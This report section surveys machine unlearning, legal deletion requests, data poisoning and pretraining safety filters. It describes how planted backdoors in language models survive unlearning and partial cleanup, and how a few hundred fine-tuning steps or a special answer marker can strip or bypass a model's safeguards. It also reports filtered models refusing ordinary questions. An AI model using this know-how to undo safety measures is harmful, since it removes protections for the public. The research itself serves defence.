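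Pretrained facts were still harder to unlearn in a direct comparison. Chew and colleagues matched real faces and landmarks with invented ones and applied NPO with identical settings. Accuracy on the fine-tuned facts fell sharply during the first pass through the data, while accuracy on the pretrained facts fell much more slowly.

#### Frequency and model size

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tested whether facts that appear more often in the training data are harder to remove. They trained small versions of GPT-2, with 20 to 210 million parameters, on 10,000 invented biographies. Some people's biographies appeared ten times as often as the others'. They then used gradient ascent to make the models forget the answers to questions such as where a person worked.

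Unlearning succeeded for both groups, judged by those questions. In the smallest model, the score fell below 20% whether the biographies had been common or rare. But when the researchers gave the model the beginning of a biography and let it continue, the score for the common biographies stayed about 20 points higher than for the rare ones. The gap between the two tests was wider in larger models, which stopped answering the questions but could complete more of the biographies.

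The team then tried OLMo-7B, a model whose pretraining data are public, so they could count how often each fact appeared. The common facts, such as well-known capital cities, appeared at least 100 times as often as the rare ones, and were again harder to remove. Even when the model stopped giving the right answer, it could often still judge that answer to be true. The trend with size comes only from the tiny models, since the researchers tested just one size of OLMo. They also unlearned questions rather than the biographies themselves. The trend may not continue up to today's largest models, but the results give no reason to expect that size makes unlearning easier.

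Wu and colleagues found that a fact is also much harder to remove if it appeared in a passage alongside facts that the model should keep. Personal details on the web usually appear in such passages. Peter W.'s phone number, for example, was in a letter about something else. Wu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on three paraphrases of a fact, instead of one, made it easier to remove. This seems to conflict with the finding that repetition makes facts harder to remove, since the repeated biographies also varied in wording. The two teams used different measures and very different amounts of repetition, so both may be right.

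Editing the weights directly may work better. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) reports a method that removes chosen facts almost completely from the model's answers while keeping its general ability and a reasonable share of related knowledge. In mid-2025, *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, looked for commercial products that offered unlearning and found none.

### Deleting with only the model and the request

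Our company has only the downloaded model and the text that someone wants removed. It could not retrain the model from scratch, because that would take the provider's computing power and the rest of the web text, which the provider has probably not released. It can't use the Newton step either, because calculating the curvature requires the remaining records.

*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, October 2026) proves that in some cases no algorithm can unlearn correctly from only the trained model and the data to be deleted. For example, a simple learner might receive points on a line, each marked "yes" or "no", and output the smallest "yes". It would output 3 both for a dataset with a "yes" at 3, 5 and 20 and for one with a "yes" at 3, 9 and 20. Retraining without the 3 would give 5 for the first dataset and 9 for the second. An unlearning algorithm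 that sees only the output "3" and the request "delete 3" cannot determine which is right.

If the algorithm chose at random, it would give the wrong answer at least half the time on one of the datasets. Suppose a properly retrained model, after any added noise, is wrong at most 1% of the time. The probability of a wrong answer then differs by a factor of at least 50. A guarantee allows a factor of e^ε, so ε must be at least ln 50, or about 3.9. If the retrained model is wrong only 0.01% of the time, ε must be at least 8.5. Radić and colleagues use a more general measure of the difference between distributions, but their argument has the same form. They show that for one standard method of drawing a boundary between two categories, no finite ε works for all datasets, even for a single deletion.

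The result depends on several conditions:

- The algorithm sees only the finished model and the data to be forgotten, with no other records, earlier versions of the model or notes from training.
- The guarantee has to hold for every dataset and every permitted request.
- The algorithm must leave a model nearly unchanged when there is nothing to delete. Otherwise it could satisfy the guarantee by always outputting the same useless model.
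- Different datasets must lead to the same model, or nearly the same one, but to clearly different models after the deletion.

A learner can avoid the last condition by memorizing more. If a model contained its whole training set, the algorithm could read out the remaining records and retrain. Radić and colleagues calculate how much a model has to store. In one version of the points-on-a-line example, the ordinary output carries about 10 bits of information about the data, but it would need roughly 1,000 bits to handle requests to delete up to 100 points. This creates a privacy risk, because an attacker might extract the extra information that makes deletion possible. DP avoids the problem by limiting each record's influence on the model, so there is little to undo when a record is deleted.

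The proofs cover simple learners, not large language models. Large language models memorize a great deal and might already contain the information a deletion needs, but nobody knows how to use that information for a certified deletion. Gradient ascent on the text to be forgotten can still make a model stop repeating a phone number, but the company has no general basis for saying that the result matches a model never trained on that text.

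### Unlearning as a cure for poison

A provider that discovers poisoned pages in its web text wants to unlearn them for a different reason, to remove the backdoor. It has all the training data and no privacy promise to keep. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models under the best possible conditions, giving each method every poisoned example. Some attacks lowered overall accuracy, some changed the answer for a particular input, and some planted a trigger word. No method could undo all of them, even with a generous computing budget.

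One of their attacks is harmless and serves only as a sensitive test of unlearning. They add faint random noise to some training examples and record it. After training, they measure how the model's error would change if each clean example changed slightly, and check whether the direction of that change aligns with the recorded noise. The alignment averages zero if the model wasn't trained on the noise and is above zero if it was, so successful unlearning should bring the average back down. This test takes a single training run, whereas many others require hundreds of shadow models.

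Despite this result, unlearning can sometimes remove poison. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning methods on small image classifiers, also giving each method all the poisoned examples, and found that success varied greatly with the type of attack. But a provider usually doesn't know which attack it faces, so it cannot choose the method that works against it.

#### Poison that nobody has found

In practice the provider will find only some of the poisoned data, and then even retraining can fail, because the new model learns the backdoor again from the rest. In the experiments of *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), an attacker manipulated 1% of the training data, and retraining did not repair the model even after the developer had removed 80% of the manipulated examples.

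In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor and 100 were not. If pretraining behaves the same way, the number of poisoned documents left in the training data matters more than the share found. Suppose an attacker has planted 1,000. A provider that removes 70% of them and spends millions on retraining leaves 300 in place, and the new model probably has the same backdoor. The provider would have to remove 90% to get down to 100.

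Changing the weights directly can work better than retraining here. Selective synaptic dampening shrinks the weights that matter much more for the known poisoned examples than for the rest of the data. The undiscovered examples rely on many of the same weights, so the method can disable the backdoor for them too. In one test, it removed a backdoor after the developer had identified only 10% of the poison. It failed completely against another attack, which mixed up two categories, and it made the model less accurate.

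Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) improved on this method in *Potion*. They poisoned between 0.2% and 2% of the data for two image classifiers, and varied how many of the poisoned examples the developer discovered, from just one to all of them. They counted how often the repaired model correctly labeled images containing the trigger.

| Method | Poison corrected | Loss of accuracy on clean images |
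|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the discovered poison | 40.7% | – |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 83.4% | 5.7 points |
| Improved version | 93.7% | 1.4 points |

These are averages over different cases, and retraining does well when the developer has found all the poison. The classifiers are also far smaller than a language model, and their trigger was a patch of white pixels, which probably depends on fewer weights than an opinion or a habit of running a certain command. Nobody has shown that this approach works for a backdoor from pretraining. A provider can also search for the remaining poison. *Delta-Influence* (2024) does this with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected the model. They are the same quantity as the Newton step H⁻¹Δ.

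### What a legal deletion request can achieve

Article 17 of the EU's GDPR gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain cases, such as when an organization collected the data unlawfully, or when they object and the organization has no overriding reason to keep it. The right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression. The article does not mention trained models, so whether it applies to them depends largely on whether a model itself contains personal data.

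In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, rejects the view that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data from it, whether by querying it or by other means that people are reasonably likely to use. A chatbot that completes a woman's phone number 95% of the time clearly fails this test. A model that no longer gives the number might also fail if ordinary fine-tuning brings it back, as fine-tuning brought back passages of novels in the experiments of Liu and colleagues.

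The board's test is less demanding than certified removal because it concerns what people can extract. A provider could in principle pass it without matching a retrained model, but would have to show that extraction is unlikely. The tests by Krishnan and colleagues and by Chew and colleagues show how easily a fact can survive in a form that the developer did not check.

California's privacy law has a narrower right to deletion, which covers only information that a business collected *from* the consumer. That would include our company's messages but usually not a page that a crawler copied from someone else's website. However, an amendment that took effect in 2025 states that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it.

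If the woman sends a request to the provider and the provider accepts it, several things can happen:

1. **The provider deletes the page from its stored data.** This keeps the page out of the next model, as filtering before training would have done, but does not change the current one. Copies of the same number on other pages also remain unless the provider looks for them.
2. **The provider blocks the number in the model's answers.** This can work quickly for a chatbot that runs on the provider's own computers. It does nothing for people who have downloaded the weights.
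3. **The provider applies an unlearning method.** The model becomes less likely to give out the number, without a guarantee, and each further request may damage it a little more.
4. **The provider retrains without the page.** Only this is certain to work, and no provider is likely to do it for one person.

Article 19 of the GDPR also requires an organization that erases data to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The provider of a freely downloadable model often doesn't know who has a copy. Our company may therefore never hear of the request and go on using the old weights.

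A regulator can demand more than an individual can. According to the European board's opinion, authorities may order the deletion of unlawfully processed data or, if that is not possible and the measure is proportionate, of the whole dataset or the model itself. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission similarly ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photographs, as well as the photographs of users who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had collected those photographs directly from its users, so it knew whose they were and which models had used them, but few developers know both things about a page from the web.

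How the company can respond to a deletion request depends on where the data came from. If a customer asks it to delete her messages, it can fine-tune again without them and truthfully tell her that the new model does not depend on them. If she asks about a forum post in the web text that contains her number, it can block the number in the assistant's answers, ask the provider for help, or switch to another model. To block the number, the company has to keep a record of it, but it can store a scrambled version that still lets it recognize the number and is hard to unscramble.

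## Safety filtering and the data assumed harmless

A provider that keeps a page out of the training data never has to make the model unlearn that page. Developers therefore filter data for dangerous material, but at different stages. Some screen only the fine-tuning data, as our company could do with its customers' messages, and so assume that the model learned nothing dangerous from the web text.

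A provider can instead filter the web text before pretraining. This can stop the model from acquiring harmful knowledge at all, but the provider still assumes that whatever passes the filter is harmless and trains on it without restriction. Whether that text is harmless depends on how good the filter is.

### Toxic pages in web corpora

The amount of harmful text in a corpus depends on how harm is defined. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala et al., 2025) sorts web pages into three classes. Toxic pages promote or assist harm, for example by romanticizing suicide or explaining how to commit fraud. Topical pages discuss the same subjects neutrally or helpfully, like a news report about a riot or a guide to recovering from addiction. Safe pages do not discuss these subjects.

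The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni to label 3 million pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. C4 and FineWeb are filtered datasets derived from Common Crawl. The model labelled 4.1% of the Common Crawl pages toxic, 2.11% of the C4 pages and 3.9% of the FineWeb pages. The table breaks these figures down by type of harm. "Ideological" covers misinformation and radicalization.

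| Dataset | Hate and violence | Ideological | Sexual | Illegal activities | Self-inflicted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| C4 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| FineWeb | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.6% |

These figures are approximate. On 491 English pages that experts had labelled by hand, the model found 79% of the toxic pages, and 87% of the pages it flagged were toxic. It did worst on hate and violence, where it had trouble with news reports that only quoted hateful statements. The test contained many difficult pages, so its error rates may not apply to the web as a whole. But most web pages are harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms matters. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pages, those pages would make up almost a quarter of the toxic pages it reported in Common Crawl.

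C4 and FineWeb already exclude pages containing words from a list of obscene terms. This works when harmful pages use those words, and C4 has much less sexual content than Common Crawl. It does little against pages that recommend starvation diets or fake cures in ordinary words. Toxic pages about self-harm make up a larger share of FineWeb than of Common Crawl, perhaps because FineWeb's other filters discard shopping sites and so leave proportionally more pages about health.

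Keywords also cannot distinguish a false claim from its correction. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, built a search index for whole training datasets because earlier audits had covered only samples. When they searched for the phrase "vaccines cause autism" in part of a version of FineWeb filtered for educational content, the top results included a page claiming that Japanese data proved it, a report that a court had rejected the claim, and a page that asked the question and answered "No".

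A filter for toxic pages can also miss dangerous knowledge. A sober virology paper might help someone build a weapon, but Mendu and colleagues would class it as safe or topical. A developer who wants to keep such knowledge out of a model has to filter by subject.

### Illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B contained 5.8 billion links to web images, with captions. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some led to child sexual abuse material. He found more than 3,000 suspected instances, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024). LAION (2024), the nonprofit that made the dataset, puts the number of confirmed live links at 1,008. LAION had run filters for such material before releasing the dataset, and withdrew it as soon as it learned of the report.

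LAION then compared the dataset with 16.2 million hashes (checksums) of known abuse images and links, supplied by child protection organizations in Britain and Canada, and with further hashes from Thiel. It did not need to open any images, because in early 2023 it had computed checksums for the whole dataset to guard against the poisoning attack that Carlini and colleagues had described. LAION removed 2,236 links, many of them probably dead, and reissued the dataset in August 2024.

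LAION concluded that filters alone are not reliable enough for this purpose. Hash matching is precise but finds only unaltered copies of images that someone has already reported. A classifier can flag new images but makes many more mistakes. The reissued dataset also leaves out about 65 million images that had suspicious captions and that a classifier rated as very likely unsafe, or roughly 29,000 for every link that matched a hash.

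Cleaning the dataset did not change the models that developers had already trained on it. Fortune (2023) reported that other applications still contained an older version of Stable Diffusion, which could produce harmful images more easily than newer versions.

### Why safety training can come undone

Some developers seem to rely heavily on training models to refuse harmful requests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a pretraining filter for sexual content and personal data but leaves detecting individual harms to future work.

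Refusal training mostly changes whether a model uses its knowledge and does not remove that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) cites earlier research that describes the effect of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. Someone who wants those abilities back only has to undo the wrapper, without teaching the model any chemistry. According to the paper's review, a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undo existing safeguards. Fine-tuning on Murakami's novels similarly brought back memorized passages of other books.

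Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, and found that fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made it ineffective. Our company could therefore weaken the provider's safeguards by fine-tuning on its customers' messages, even if it screened every message and found nothing dangerous.

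### Filtering biology out of pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether safeguards last longer if the model never learns the dangerous material. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion came from a final phase with more scientific and instructional text. Their full filter has two stages:

1. A language model extracts key terms from 24,453 documents about potentially dangerous biology. Any training document with fewer than two of these terms passes without further checks.
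2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and rejects those it considers hazardous.

The filter used less than 1% of the computation that training required. The researchers' strong filter rejects every document that the keyword list flags, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. The weak filter is the same in the main phase but uses both the keyword list and the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%.

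The researchers measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original test right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a version in which the model scores each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no measurable loss of general knowledge.

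#### Resistance to further training

The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subjects. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text had undone circuit breaking, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the filtered subjects.

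The attack was small in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two processors and using less than 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can easily run thousands more. They expect the data to be the main obstacle, because creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. This is plausible for secret or practical know-how, but less reassuring for knowledge in published papers, which an attacker only has to collect.

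Filtering also does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on biology paper abstracts, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt.

The researchers point out that an attacker who can find the right document could simply read it, so the model may add little. That seems right for a single fact, but a capable model might help more by combining many documents. The researchers' models are too weak to test this. The models had no chat training, and the researchers stopped training them once the unfiltered model answered about half of the original WMDP-Bio questions correctly.

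#### The documents that nobody checked

In the main phase, 91.58% of documents passed because they contained too few keywords, and no classifier or person checked their content. A hazardous document could pass if it used only one of the listed terms, or if it was in another language or in slang.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hazardous biology classifier of O'Brien and colleagues catches 98% of hazardous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Even a 2% miss rate can leave a lot of hazardous text. If 100,000 of 100 million documents were hazardous, 2,000 of them would remain in the training data.

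The filter also covers only one subject. A list of terms about pathogens will not remove instructions for making a chemical poison. A biology filter is not designed to catch planted text, which can pass even general quality filters, or a person's phone number on a gardening page. Filtering makes the remaining corpus safer on that one subject, but the provider still has to trust it in every other respect.

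### Better filters

Other filters have had much smaller effects. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe experiments at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because guessing would get 25% right:

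(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

So about two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing remained. The researchers chose a threshold that caused no significant loss on other tests. They did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

Their work also shows how hard it is to judge a filter in advance. They first tested several classifiers on documents written by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 score (which combines precision and the share of harmful documents found) of 0.96, ahead of a much smaller fine-tuned model at 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used it to check the small model's decisions. Filtering with both models slightly increased accuracy on hazardous questions, whereas filtering with the small model alone reduced it. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial test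 documents.

#### Filtering parts of documents

Removing whole documents is wasteful when only a sentence or two is unwanted. An article about water-saving farms, for example, may mention diseases that spread through salad. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. Their models had at most 1.8 billion parameters and were too small to do anything dangerous, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

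In the largest model, filtering tokens was far more effective than removing documents. An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the usual training computation to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered model. The token-filtered model also scored around chance on two medical exams.

The advantage over unlearning was smaller. To restore the largest model's medical knowledge by fine-tuning, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after the unlearning method RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering, but they compared it with different safeguards. They also measured answers to questions, while Rathi and Radford measured how well the models predicted medical text.

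Compared with no filtering, both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew. Souly and colleagues found that a roughly constant number of poisoned documents is enough for a backdoor, which suggests that larger corpora need more accurate filters. Both findings may be right, because an attacker designs poisoned documents to teach one narrow behaviour, while a few stray medical pages cannot teach a model medicine. It is also unclear how far the filtering trend extends, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls it an open question whether such results apply to models trained on biological data instead of text.

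#### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

A provider can also use the unwanted text to make the model worse at predicting it. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) interleaves pretraining on a filtered corpus with steps of gradient ascent on the unwanted text, as in unlearning. To make a 1-billion-parameter model match an unfiltered one, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text as after filtering alone. This result again concerns medicine, and the provider still has to identify the unwanted material in advance.

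### Confining dangerous knowledge to removable weights

Filtering works badly when the provider misses some of the dangerous documents. Another approach is to train on them but confine what the model learns to a small set of weights, which the provider deletes before release. Shilov and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Reserve a few of the network's units for the dangerous subject.
2. When a training document is labelled dangerous, update only the reserved weights.
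3. When a document is labelled harmless, switch the reserved weights off, so that the model learns to manage without them.
4. When the label is uncertain, train normally.
5. After training, set the reserved weights to zero.

Reserving some weights for labelled text and deleting them after training is less sensitive to missed documents than filtering. In one test, researchers trained a small model on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled text. Once the labelled text had made the reserved weights useful for Spanish, the unlabelled text apparently changed mostly those weights too.

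They also removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the knowledge, the same as after strict filtering and seven times as many as after RMU. The method used about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects. Its models have separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stands in for specialized code. A provider could leave the virology module in for a trusted vaccine laboratory and delete it for everyone else. Otherwise it would have to train a separate model for each group of users, which in the paper's experiment would have taken five times as much computation.

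The researchers measured a model's knowledge of a subject by how much training an ordinary model needs to predict text on that subject equally well. A score of 1 means no knowledge is missing. When only half the data had labels, deleting a module lowered the score to 0.60, while filtering lowered it only to 0.85. Even a score of 0.60 is far from ignorance, partly because any model that knows English can predict much of a virology paper.

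In tests by Roland and colleagues, the method closely matched filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters when all the data was labelled. But their test of resistance to fine-tuning used only about half a million tokens, while the attack by O'Brien and colleagues used roughly 600 times as many. They also did not test how post-training affects the separation. Some subjects overlap too much to separate, since the same knowledge can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon.

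Removable weights reduce how much a provider has to trust its labels, but the provider still has to identify dangerous subjects before training, because a subject nobody thought of will have no module to delete.

### The case for keeping some harmful data

Some researchers argue that a model must be trained on harmful text to avoid producing it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a language model with 1 billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 and varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abusive posts. They raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points.

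Adding more 4chan text made the models more toxic after pretraining, but it also made the toxicity easier to correct with steering, which shifts a model's internal activity while it writes. With steering, models trained on some 4chan text produced less toxic text than the model trained only on C4. The benefit held only up to a point, and the researchers warn against using as much as 25% 4chan text.

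#### Why rare concepts are hard to steer

Their explanation concerns how a network represents concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the network's internal activity. A network has more concepts than dimensions, so these directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its greatest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

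where each v is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept is independent of all the others, and 1 means that it shares a direction with one of them. In a toy network with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest. Its entanglement fell towards their average of about 0.8 as the researchers added more examples.

If toxicity is rare in the training data, the direction that represents it in the model may overlap heavily with those of unrelated concepts, so steering away from toxicity would also disrupt them. In the real models, the evidence that toxic training data makes this representation clearer is statistically significant but modest. Simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity recognized toxic text about one percentage point more accurately, on average, when the training data included 25%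 4chan text.

#### Facts and tendencies

Work on safety filtering has produced similar results. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue that unsafe patterns are hard to remove once a model has learned them. But O'Brien and colleagues report that the project's models trained on filtered data were sometimes easier to trick with prompts than those trained on unfiltered data, even after both had received safety training. The filtered models were also not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning.

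O'Brien and colleagues suggest that how well filtering works depends on what the developer wants to prevent. Building a weapon requires precise facts, which come from a small part of the training data, so a developer can remove them. Filtering is less suited to preventing abuse, because a model can insult people with words it learned from polite text, and it may need examples of abuse to recognize what it should avoid.

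Rathi and Radford's experiments support this distinction. They trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions while still answering ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. They think the model learned this easily because it only had to separate familiar from unfamiliar text. That wouldn't work for toxicity, since toxic text mostly consists of familiar words.

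A filtered model can still refuse the wrong questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Filtered models were also worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a provider might struggle to teach such a model to discuss one and refuse the other.

#### Who controls the model

The argument for keeping harmful data is strongest when the developer controls how people use the model. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a model that keeps its hazardous knowledge but gives hazardous answers only when a special marker precedes its reply. The provider's software adds the marker for authorized users, and the model refuses if a user types it into the prompt. But anyone who downloads the weights can insert the marker before the reply themselves.

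Steering has the same weakness, because anyone with the weights can run the model without it and get the more toxic output. Our company could still benefit from a base model that is easy to steer, because it runs the assistant and its customers never get the weights. For a model that anyone can download, it is safer to keep hazardous science out of the training data, or to delete the weights that hold it before release. None of these arguments justifies keeping the child sexual abuse images found in LAION-5B, which are illegal to possess and harm the children in them each time someone copies them.
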